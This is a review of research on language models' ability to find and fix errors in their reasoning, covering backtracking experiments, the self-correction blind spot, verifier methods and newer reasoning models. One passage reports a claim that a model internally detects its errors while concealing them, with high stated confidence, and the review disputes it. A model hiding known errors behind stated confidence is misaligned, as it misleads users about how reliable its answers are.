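PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, and four of the five models that judged them were other models, so the test only partly measures whether a model can find its own errors, which self-correction requires. In the whole-trace format, PaLM 2 located only 0.4% to 6% of the errors in each task. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did even worse on the same traces, locating at most 1.3%, so PaLM 2's failure is not good evidence that it is especially bad at finding its own errors. Tyen and colleagues also warn that PaLM 2's results are probably biased, because they selected the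 traces according to whether its answers were right.

Better evidence comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who showed 14 open models the same error in two positions. In one, the error was part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. A model might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but simply end its turn after "writing" the same thing itself. Tsui measured the gap as

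blind spot = 1 − (success rate on "own" errors ÷ success rate on user's errors)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its "own" would have a blind spot of 65%. The actual average was 64.5% overall and 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, including logical deduction and object tracking from BIG-Bench Mistake.

This experiment measures correction rather than localization, and the models had not made the errors themselves. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Still, the 2023 test gave each model a trace to judge, which is closer to Tsui's easier condition of presenting errors as a user's. Its scores may therefore overstate how often the same models would have noticed a mistake while writing.

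Newer models have long superseded GPT-4, PaLM 2, GPT-4o and the other ordinary models in the 2023 and 2024 tests, so the older models' scores do not show what current models can do.

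## Testing whether a model can repair an error it is shown

Tyen and colleagues tested correction separately from mistake-finding. They used the labels in BIG-Bench Mistake to cut PaLM 2's traces just before the first error, then had PaLM 2 write the rest again. Because PaLM 2 was revising its own traces, this tested self-correction more closely than the mistake-finding test did.

### The backtracking procedure

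The procedure relies on a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, and temperature controls how the scores turn into probabilities. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and the temperature is *T*, piece *i* has the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If a model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the more likely word's probability to 94%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so it continues the same text in the same way every time. Cutting a trace just before a mistake and asking the model to continue would therefore reproduce the mistake.

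Tyen and colleagues therefore raised the temperature for one step. For the word-sorting trace in which Thought 4 drops "hypochlorite", the procedure is:

1. PaLM 2 writes the original trace at temperature 0.
2. The label gives Thought 4 as the first error. (If the label were "no error", the trace would stay as it is.)
3. The researchers keep the question and Thoughts 1 to 3, and discard the rest.
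4. PaLM 2 writes a new Thought 4 at temperature 1. If it matches the old one exactly, PaLM 2 tries again, up to eight times in all.
5. PaLM 2 continues from the new Thought 4 to the answer at temperature 0.

The retries matter because PaLM 2 often repeated the original step even at temperature 1. If a model repeats a step 90% of the time, eight independent tries have only a 57% chance of producing a different step.

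Nobody checks whether the replacement step is better than the original, so a reworded Thought 4 that still left out "hypochlorite" would pass. The score depends only on the final answer, so a repair can count as a success even when the new trace is faulty.

As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from a random location in each trace. Any gain from the control would come mostly from giving the model a second try.

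### What the true location adds

The true location fixed more wrong answers than a random one on every task, and never lost more right answers:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
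| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

On the object-tracking task, PaLM 2 fixed 112 of 255 wrong answers when given the true location of the error, and 52 when given a random location. Across the five tasks, it fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers with the true location as with a random one. The advantage was largest on the bracket task, which has the longest reasoning traces, so a randomly chosen step is rarely the one containing the error.

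The random-location control doesn't isolate the effect of a second try. The random location is sometimes the true one, especially in short traces, and sometimes an earlier step, which also leaves only correct steps before it. Both cases make the true location look less valuable than it is. But the random choice can also be "no error", which leaves a faulty trace unchanged and makes the control look worse.

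Luck may explain some of the fixes. Object tracking and logical deduction, the tasks with the most fixes in both conditions, are multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench. On a question with five options, randomly switching from a wrong answer to another option would give the right answer one time in four. Most of PaLM 2's original right answers on logical deduction came from faulty traces, so many of its new right answers probably did too.

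### When repairs cost more than they gain

When a trace contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, as in the word-sorting example, backtracking can lose that answer because the new steps may lead to a wrong one.

Whether backtracking pays therefore depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let *a* be its original accuracy, *g* the share of wrong answers that backtracking fixes, and *l* the share of right answers that it loses. Then

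change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

and the gains and losses cancel out when

*a* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

For object tracking, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers (*g*) and lost 6.7% of its right ones (*l*). Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point, above which accuracy falls, is about 87%. By the same formula, it is 76% for logical deduction, 73% for closing brackets and 68% for word sorting. Arithmetic has no break-even point below 100%, because PaLM 2 lost none of its right answers.

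These break-even points are rough. The object-tracking loss is three answers out of 45, compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 18%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 71% to 97%.

The accuracy of a real model that starts at 99% would probably not fall as far as 92.8%. When the labels are correct, the procedure changes only traces that contain errors, so the only right answers it can lose are those that came from faulty traces. A model may have few of these on tasks that are easy for it, as Puduppully and colleagues' models did on problems no longer than those they were trained on.

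Telling models which of their answers are right would prevent most losses of right answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models were told only whether their first answer was right or wrong. They kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they reviewed their answers without being told. Much of that gain came from leaving right answers alone, which takes no skill at repair. Tyen and colleagues' procedure did not protect right answers in this way, so its gains on wrong answers are better evidence about whether models can correct errors.

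### How accurate the location must be

Outside an experiment, the error's location would have to come from a person or a verifier, and either can be wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated verifiers of different accuracy. One with 70% accuracy gave the true label for 70% of traces and a wrong label for the rest. The wrong labels followed the distribution of error locations in the dataset.

Once accuracy in locating mistakes reached about 60% to 70%, backtracking fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it lost of right ones on most tasks. On three tasks, this was true even with random locations, so the threshold is not sharp. No model reached an average of 60% in the mistake-finding test, so PaLM 2 would have needed help from a person or a better verifier to backtrack reliably on these tasks.

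The range of 60% to 70% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because repair has to meet a stricter condition when the model is more accurate to begin with. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the share of wrong answers fixed, *g*, only has to exceed the share of right answers lost, *l*. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so *g* would have to be nine times *l*. Even when the model was given the exact location of each error, only arithmetic met that condition.

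However, the simulation did not distinguish wrong guesses that placed the error too early from those that placed it too late, and a verifier whose mistakes were mostly early would do less damage at the same accuracy. Samanta and colleagues found that models were two to four times as likely to reach a right answer from a clean prefix as from one containing an error. In an example of a late cut from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the first 75% of a wrong solution to a competition problem was kept, and the model continued along the same faulty line.

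### Repair or a second attempt?

Tyen and colleagues overstate the models' correction abilities when they call them "robust". Even when the true location of the mistake was supplied, between 56% and 82% of wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of these answers had no labelled mistake and so never went through backtracking. In arithmetic, the counts imply at least 17 such cases, but excluding those 17 would raise the success rate only from 18% to 19%.

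The experiment does not show why the other repairs failed. PaLM 2 may have made the same mistake in different words, or corrected it and then made another one later. The procedure backtracked only once, so it could not correct a second mistake. Longer traces have more steps where a second mistake could occur, but length cannot fully explain the failures, because the arithmetic traces were the shortest and had the lowest success rate.

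Samanta and colleagues raise the more basic objection that resampling from a correct prefix requires only the ability to generate text. PaLM 2 only had to write the next line, and a model that could not recognise or explain any error might do just as well. Samanta and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own backtracking method, and leave open whether it is genuine self-correction or a structured form of resampling.

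The success rates are therefore weak evidence about a separate skill of repair, but they can still show where a model needs help. The true-location and random-location tests used the same model, prompt and sampling method, and differed only in where they cut the trace. Supplying the true location roughly doubled the number of fixes, so knowing where the error was made up a large part of what PaLM 2 lacked.

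This reply is incomplete because, besides cutting the trace at a random point, a model could discard all of it and start again at temperature 1, without knowing where the error is. Tyen and colleagues did not test this. If a fresh start worked equally well, knowing the location would let the model generate less text but would not produce more right answers.

### Keeping the prefix or starting again

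In a direct replication, people would label the errors in a stronger model's reasoning traces, and the model would backtrack from those errors. One control would have the model start afresh. The closest later experiments include a fresh start but don't use human labels.

In *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model attempted each of 30 competition problems 32 times. A process reward model marked the first error in each wrong attempt, and the Qwen model then continued 32 times from the steps before that error. These continuations solved eight problems that the model had never solved from scratch. The model solved only one problem from scratch that it never solved by continuing.

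This is weaker evidence for keeping the prefix than it looks, because continuing from prefixes can get many more attempts than starting again. A problem with 32 wrong attempts could have up to 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each, or 1,024 in total, compared with 32 fresh attempts. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve the problem 28% of the time, and 1,024 would almost always solve it. The result shows that failed traces can contain usable work, but not that continuing from that work is better than starting again.

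Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, made a fairer comparison on much harder material. They took 334 problems that another small Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared a failed trace with a reference solution to find the first error, then made 32 new attempts from each of several starting points. The number of problems it solved at least once was:

- 40 from the question alone
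- 31 from the question and the prefix before the error
- 29 from the same prefix with the wrong step left in
- 80 from the prefix and a replacement step that the model had written with the reference solution in view.

Knowing where the error was did not help here. The clean prefix did no better than a fresh start, and hardly better than leaving the mistake in place. Some of the locations may have been wrong, since a model supplied them. But the choice of problems probably matters more. Resampling can only find solutions that the model has some chance of writing, and these were problems on which that chance was tiny. What helped was a better next step. (The paper also reports average success rates, which rank the four conditions in the same order. They are hard to reconcile with these counts, however: the rate for fresh starts is 0.098%, but solving 40 problems at least once in 32 attempts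 implies at least 0.37%.)

The results are more favourable on problems a model is able to solve. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut a reasoning model's failed traces at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low. The drop may mark a harmful error, but they did not label the errors to check. They also capped the total length, so continuations from later cuts had less room to finish.

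Jeon and colleagues then trained a small network to choose where to cut, using only whether the new answers were right. At each cut, they added a short instruction to resolve the problem concisely. Averaged over four reasoning models and six sets of maths problems, the chosen cuts beat random cuts, a plain fresh start, and a fresh start with the same instruction. The last comparison is the most useful because both conditions included the instruction, but only one kept earlier reasoning. It suggests that keeping the reasoning before a well-chosen cut can help. However, the network learned where continuing works best, which may not be just before the first error.

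### Leaving the mistake in view

None of these experiments shows whether models can repair a mistake they can see. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the wrong step stays in the text. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, flags a suspicious calculation in a grade-school maths solution. A message then tells the model that the step looks wrong and asks it to redo only that step. With the best wording of the message, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps the probe had flagged and kept all the right steps the probe had flagged by mistake.

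That is lower than PaLM 2's success rate on any of the five backtracking tasks, although one test measures correct steps and the other correct final answers. One possible reason for the gap is that models tend to repeat text already in their context. If so, backtracking is more likely to produce a right answer because it hides the mistake, but for the same reason it is a poor test of understanding.

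Li also left the faulty solution in view and added a hint about where the error was. With the hint, GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of 168 solutions instead of 45, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 19 of 148 instead of 43. DeepSeek corrected 8 of 30 instead of 5, although Li states that hints hurt every model. The models had produced the hints themselves, and many were probably wrong, so these results are weak evidence against the 2023 claim. Li suggests repeating the test with error locations labelled by people.

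Sometimes backtracking is not possible. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) might turn on roaming for the wrong phone line, and deleting that step from its trace would not turn roaming off. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 such situations just after an agent had made a real error. They then had twelve models continue from them, with and without being told which action was wrong.

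Without help, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9 of 38 errors in simulated customer-service tasks, and it corrected 14 when told where each error was. The other eleven models corrected none, even when told the location. In two other sets of tasks, telling models the location didn't change the total number of corrections, which was 11 in 444 runs for one set and 8 in 538 runs for the other.

Some of these errors may have been impossible to fix, since the researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the 129. Most of the models were also continuing from an error that another model had made. But the models made many more corrections when given a written repair plan, so they could fix at least some of the errors, though most models needed more than the error's location to do so.

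## Why finding a faulty step is harder than repairing it

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why models are worse at locating errors than at repairing them. The first is that errors may show only in later steps, the second is that locating an error takes more correct judgements than repairing it, and the third is that models treat their own text differently from text from other sources. Only the third has strong support from interventions (experiments that change one thing and measure the effect), and it explains failures of self-correction better than the 2023 result. The first two rest mainly on arithmetic and correlations, though interventions in small models show how a false step can pass a check.

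### Errors that show later

Many verifiers read a trace from the start and stop at the first step that looks wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this step may be a consequence of the error rather than its source. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), applies two tests to each step:

- The incoming test asks whether the step follows from the question and the steps accepted so far.
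- The outgoing test asks whether the next step follows from this one. The last step passes automatically.

Suppose that ten theatre tickets cost £74 in total, with adult tickets at £9 and child tickets at £5. How many are adult tickets? The right answer is six, but a model writes the four steps below, and a slightly careless verifier checks them:

| Step | Incoming test | Outgoing test |
|---|---|---|
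| 1. Ten child tickets would cost 10 × £5 = £50. | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Each adult ticket adds £9 to that total. | Pass | Pass |
| 3. The real total is £74 − £50 = £24 higher. | Pass | Fail |
| 4. So there are 24 ÷ 9 = 2⅔ adult tickets. | Fail | Pass |

Step 2 is the first error, because replacing a child ticket with an adult one adds only £4. The verifier accepts it because the question gives £9 as the adult price. Step 3 is true, and nothing looks wrong until Step 4 produces two-thirds of a ticket. The incoming test alone would flag Step 4. Adding the outgoing test flags Step 3 instead, which is closer to the error but still wrong.

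Let *I*ᵢ be 1 if step *i* passes the incoming test and 0 if it fails, and let *O*ᵢ be the same for the outgoing test. Wang and colleagues compare two positions:

rejection point = the smallest *i* with *I*ᵢ = 0

exposure point = the smallest *i* with *I*ᵢ = 0 or *O*ᵢ = 0

In the ticket trace, the rejection point is Step 4 and the exposure point is Step 3. The exposure point can never come after the rejection point, because every step that fails the incoming test counts towards both.

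Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule based on incoming tests alone can always find the exposure point. They imagine two traces in which every step passes the incoming test. In the first, Step 1 fails the outgoing test, while in the second, every step passes that test too. The exposure point is Step 1 in the first trace and the second has none, but a rule that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both because those results are identical.

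The proof is sound, but what it shows is limited. The definition of the exposure point includes the outgoing test, so a rule that ignores this test was bound to miss the exposure point sometimes. The exposure point is also not always the first error. It comes after the first error in the ticket trace, and it can also come before it. If Step 5 is the first error and does not follow from Step 4, then Step 4 fails the outgoing test even though it is sound. A perfect incoming test would have rejected Step 2 of the ticket trace immediately, so the practical case for PRO depends on verifiers making mistakes, which they often do.

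### Tracing an alarm back to its source

PRO uses the exposure point only as a starting point, and works in three stages:

1. It applies both tests to each step.
2. If a step passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller steps and checks them again. If the problem disappears, PRO withdraws the alarm.
3. A model lists up to five possible sources of the error from the whole trace, including the step that raised the alarm. PRO rewrites each candidate and tests the new version, then asks the model to choose the most likely source.

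In the ticket trace, rewriting Step 2 to add £4 per adult ticket makes it fit both the question and Step 3. Rewriting Step 3 does not help, because the real total is still £24 higher and Step 4 still does not follow. That should lead the model to choose Step 2.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks only forwards. They used 400 grade-school maths traces from ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, half of which contained a planted error. Each cell gives GoV's result, then PRO's:

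| Model | Maths: errors located | Maths: clean traces passed | Medicine: errors located | Medicine: clean traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% → 68.1% | 94.8% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% → 76.8% | 97.4% → 90.7% | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% → 80.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 92.8% | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

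In maths, PRO located 2.2 percentage points more of the errors on average but passed 1.9 points fewer of the clean traces, so its balanced accuracy barely changed. In medicine, it located 11.2 points more of the errors but passed 7.7 points fewer of the clean traces. Balanced accuracy in medicine rose only from 51.6% to 53.3%, while average F1 rose from about 37% to 47% because F1 depends more on the lower of the two rates. PRO did best with Llama 3.3 in medicine, where it located more than twice as many errors and rejected few extra clean traces.

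One medical trace, which explains why a ten-year-old boy has developed diabetes, shows the kind of error PRO is meant to catch. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the immune system's role, and Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV flagged Step 5, where the mistake is obvious, while PRO flagged Step 2.

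Wang and colleagues also removed parts of PRO to see what each contributed. With Qwen2.5-32B on the maths traces, a version without the outgoing test, splitting or choice among candidates located 56.3% of the errors. Adding the outgoing test and splitting reduced this to 44.9%, and then adding the choice among candidates raised it to 68.1%. The outgoing test therefore makes a verifier worse at locating errors if it treats each alarm as the source of the error. The full version still located no more errors than GoV did with the same model.

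Late flags were a minority of the failures in Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces, which suggests that delay is not the main obstacle. When verifiers without the reference answer judged 107 faulty traces, they flagged a step too late in 20.9% of cases, a step too early in 14.7%, and no step at all in 38.3%. Delay could explain the late flags and perhaps some of the missed errors.

The delay between an error and its visible effects seems to matter more in long runs by coding agents. In *TrajAudit* (2026), 81% of a diagnostic tool's wrong guesses came after the labelled step, by 14.5 steps on average. The tool located only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. The paper's explanation is that a bad plan often has no visible effect until the agent acts on it. That is plausible, but the figures are correlational, and an early error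 also has more steps after it where a wrong guess could land.

### How a false step passes a check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of four small models to see how they check simple sums. The models could often detect an error when a solution contained 5 + 8 = 16 but concluded that Jane has 13 apples, but they usually accepted the solution if it gave 16 both times. When a solution with this repeated error was paired with a correct one, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both correctly in only 12.4% of pairs. Yet all four models always got the sum right when they had to complete it themselves.

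The models mostly compared the two numbers instead of redoing the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a few attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. These heads are in the middle layers of the network, but the correct sum becomes available only in higher layers.

Two interventions support this account. Replacing the activations of six of these heads changed the models' verdicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right sum was available at layer 22, and adding that layer's activations to layer 1 improved the model's accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81%.

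This is good evidence of a cause, but only for single-digit sums in models with fewer than four billion parameters. A model that writes out its own calculation before judging could avoid the problem, because the result would then be in the text. The finding also suggests that later steps don't always expose errors, since a verifier that only checks whether the numbers match can accept a wrong number that later steps repeat.

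### Many judgements or one continuation

To locate an error, a verifier must accept every sound step before it and then reject the faulty one. Each sound step is another chance for a false alarm, so the risk grows with the number of steps. A repair needs only one continuation that reaches the right answer. If each continuation independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time, although someone still has to recognise which one. Repair can also work when the guessed location of the error is too early, because the steps kept before it are still correct.

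*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge each step of an AI agent's work. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that early mistakes cause later ones, which makes the original mistake hard to identify. But the gap could also arise because locating the first error requires several correct judgements. If judgements were independent and each had an 81.6% chance of being right, two in a row would both be right 67% of the time, and three in a row 54%. Real judgements are not independent, so this calculation shows only that the gap could arise without early mistakes causing later ones.

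Wang and colleagues also tested GoV and PRO on an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. As the problem size rose from 2 to 8, GoV's F1 with Llama 3.3 fell from 99.4% to 46.6%, and PRO's fell from 98.4% to 56.5%. PRO's lead at size 8 fits the idea that errors in longer traces can spread through more steps before they become visible. But longer traces also require more judgements, which could explain why both scores fell. Separating the two explanations would require traces of equal length in which the same kind of error becomes visible at different points.

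The comparison also assumes that a good continuation exists. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with two small Qwen3 reasoning models on hard maths problems. They took traces with wrong answers, cut them at many points, and usually sampled 8 or 16 continuations from each cut. The traces fell into three groups:

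- **Capability gaps:** the success rate was never above 10%, even when the model started again from the question alone.
- **Lost partway:** the model had a better chance at first, but from some step onwards the rate stayed at or below 10%.
- **Near misses:** the model still had a better chance at the last point tested.

More than half of the wrong traces were capability gaps, so knowing where the error was would rarely have helped. Among traces lost partway, the median point of no return was 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, so the model could have restarted usefully from many earlier steps. Repairing an error is therefore easier than finding it only when the model can solve the problem.

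Li suggests that repair also gets harder as models improve, because stronger models make "deeper" errors. Li's evidence is that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's rate comes from only 30 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

### The model's own words

Tsui tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't try, by putting the same errors in a user's message and in the model's own reply. The test, Self-Correction Bench, takes its errors from three sources: 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A; 1,313 grade-school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted an error; and 448 solutions from PRM800K with real model errors.

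The score is the share of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right answer. Tsui also tried adding a single word after the error in the model's reply. The average scores of the 14 models, none of them trained to reason at length, were:

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
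| Error in the reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The models' success at fixing errors dropped by an average of 64.5% when the errors were in their own replies. Adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The models could clearly fix most of these errors, since one uninformative word was enough to make them do so.

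This doesn't show that a model recognises its own text and trusts it too much, because a model is expected to reply to a user's message but can simply stop after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" makes stopping there unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Every test case also contains an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

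Tsui also intervened inside two models. The difference between their average activations in the two conditions gave a "direction" that represents the conversational role. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this direction, towards the state associated with a user's error, raised its success rate on errors in its own grade-school maths replies from 1.9% to 25.8%, still well below its 65.2% on users' errors. A random change of the same size had no effect. The role of the text therefore affects whether the model corrects it. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

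Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. In five common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contained no words like "Wait" or "However". In two datasets of traces by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Most of this reduction came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors. A small part came from it getting worse at correcting users' errors, which also narrows the gap between the two.

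Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces overcame 91.6% of the grade-school maths errors in its own replies and 88.9% of those in users' messages. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, from 56.7% to 90.2% across the three sets, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

Learning to correct inserted errors may not help a model correct its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and fix errors planted in reasoning traces. The training brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks, and when a model caught its own error, it often repeated the same mistake. Tsui trained on natural reasoning traces instead, which may work better, but measured the 76.0% reduction on errors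 the model had not made itself.

The blind spot also can't explain the main result of 2023, because those models missed about half or more of the errors even though they received the traces as text to review. It is an additional obstacle when a model has to notice a mistake while writing.

### Signals that a trace has gone wrong

A model might register an error internally without mentioning it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a reasoning trace would end in a wrong answer. The probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked to rate its confidence, the model averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces, almost the same as its 4.87 for right ones.

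Yuan and colleagues overstate their findings when they say that the model detects its errors and conceals them. The probe scored 0.79 using the first step alone, often before there was any error to detect, so it was probably responding partly to how hard the problem was. It did tend to give wrong traces higher error scores than right ones on the same problem, but the difference was small for one of the four models compared.

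The signal was also of little use for repairing errors. Shifting activations away from the "error" direction improved accuracy by at most four percentage points. Replacing part of an incorrect trace's activations with those from a correct trace lowered accuracy, in one case to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but does not cause them. That may be true, but the failed replacement is weak evidence for it, because blending the activations of two different texts could disrupt almost any computation.

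One can also know that a trace is wrong without knowing where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues' probe predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier using simple features of the text. They then trained another probe on the smaller model to find the point of no return. In ten runs, this second probe never beat a rule that always picked a point the same fraction of the way through the trace. The labels for the point of no return were noisy, and cleaner labels or a better probe might still work.

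### The spectral model

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state, and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing. If the matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the state at step *t* − 1 affects the state at step *t*, the combined effect over *T* steps is

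*F* = *J*_T ⋯ *J*₂*J*₁

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If *F* acts on a disturbance again and again, the disturbance eventually dies out when ρ is below 1, and can persist or grow otherwise. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the word's relative effect on the internal state is greater than

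(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The evidence for the first claim is a correlation. Ordinary text models had estimated values of ρ from 1.08 to 1.42 and blind spots of 61% to 70%, while models trained with reinforcement learning had values from 0.74 to 0.91 and blind spots of 8% to 14%. But the two groups differ in their training, so many other measurements would separate them equally well. A stronger test would be to change ρ in one model, keep everything else the same, and check whether the blind spot changes.

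The second claim has a more serious problem. For Llama 3 8B, with an estimated ρ of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, but under their theory only those models have a blind spot. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, at which there should be no blind spot to remove. Their proof also derives that the word's effect must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

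Even the link between fading and correction is doubtful, because a disturbance could fade from the model's internal state while the wrong statement stayed in the text. The spectral model is therefore still only a conjectured explanation of the blind spot.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model's own conversation makes errors harder to notice, moving the text to a new conversation should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 here has its usual meaning, combining precision and recall:

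| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly outperformed a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but did not clearly outperform reviewing only once in the same session (*p* = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over both. The updated version excludes one run of the single-review condition because 92% of that run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. With that run included, the advantage over a single review would have been significant (*p* = 0.043).

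The experiment's same-session reviews were in Korean and its new-session reviews were in English. The scoring compared both with a Korean list of errors, so language could have raised or lowered either group's scores. The errors were also planted, so even the same-session reviewer was not looking for its own natural mistakes. Using a new session is still reasonable, because it takes little effort and a second review in the old session seems to add mostly false alarms, but every form of review found less than 30% of the errors.

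## Whether models trained to reason at length find errors better

None of the models that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023 was trained to write long reasoning traces. Reasoning models are, and they often interrupt a trace with phrases like "Wait, that's not right". This habit could help a model find errors in finished traces and in the trace it is still writing, but these abilities need separate tests. Researchers can check a model's answer about a finished trace against the step labelled as wrong. They mostly have to use the correctness of the final answer to infer whether a model caught an error while writing.

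### The 2023 test with newer models

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) gave an early sign of improvement. QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open reasoning models, was about as good as GPT-4o at locating the first error in maths solutions, and OpenAI's o1-mini was better than both. All three models are now obsolete.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, returned to the original test and ran newer models on BIG-Bench Mistake. Some of their exact-step accuracies, with GPT-4's from 2023 for comparison, were:

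| Model | Word sorting | Tracking swapped objects | Logical deduction | Multi-step arithmetic | Closing brackets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 62.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 17.1% | 39.8% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 83.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.7% | 92.0% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.2% | 94.6% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 29.2% | 86.8% | 25.0% | 78.3% | 35.8% | 51.0% |
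| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50.8% | 83.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 2.8% | 82.9% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 15.2% | 46.8% |

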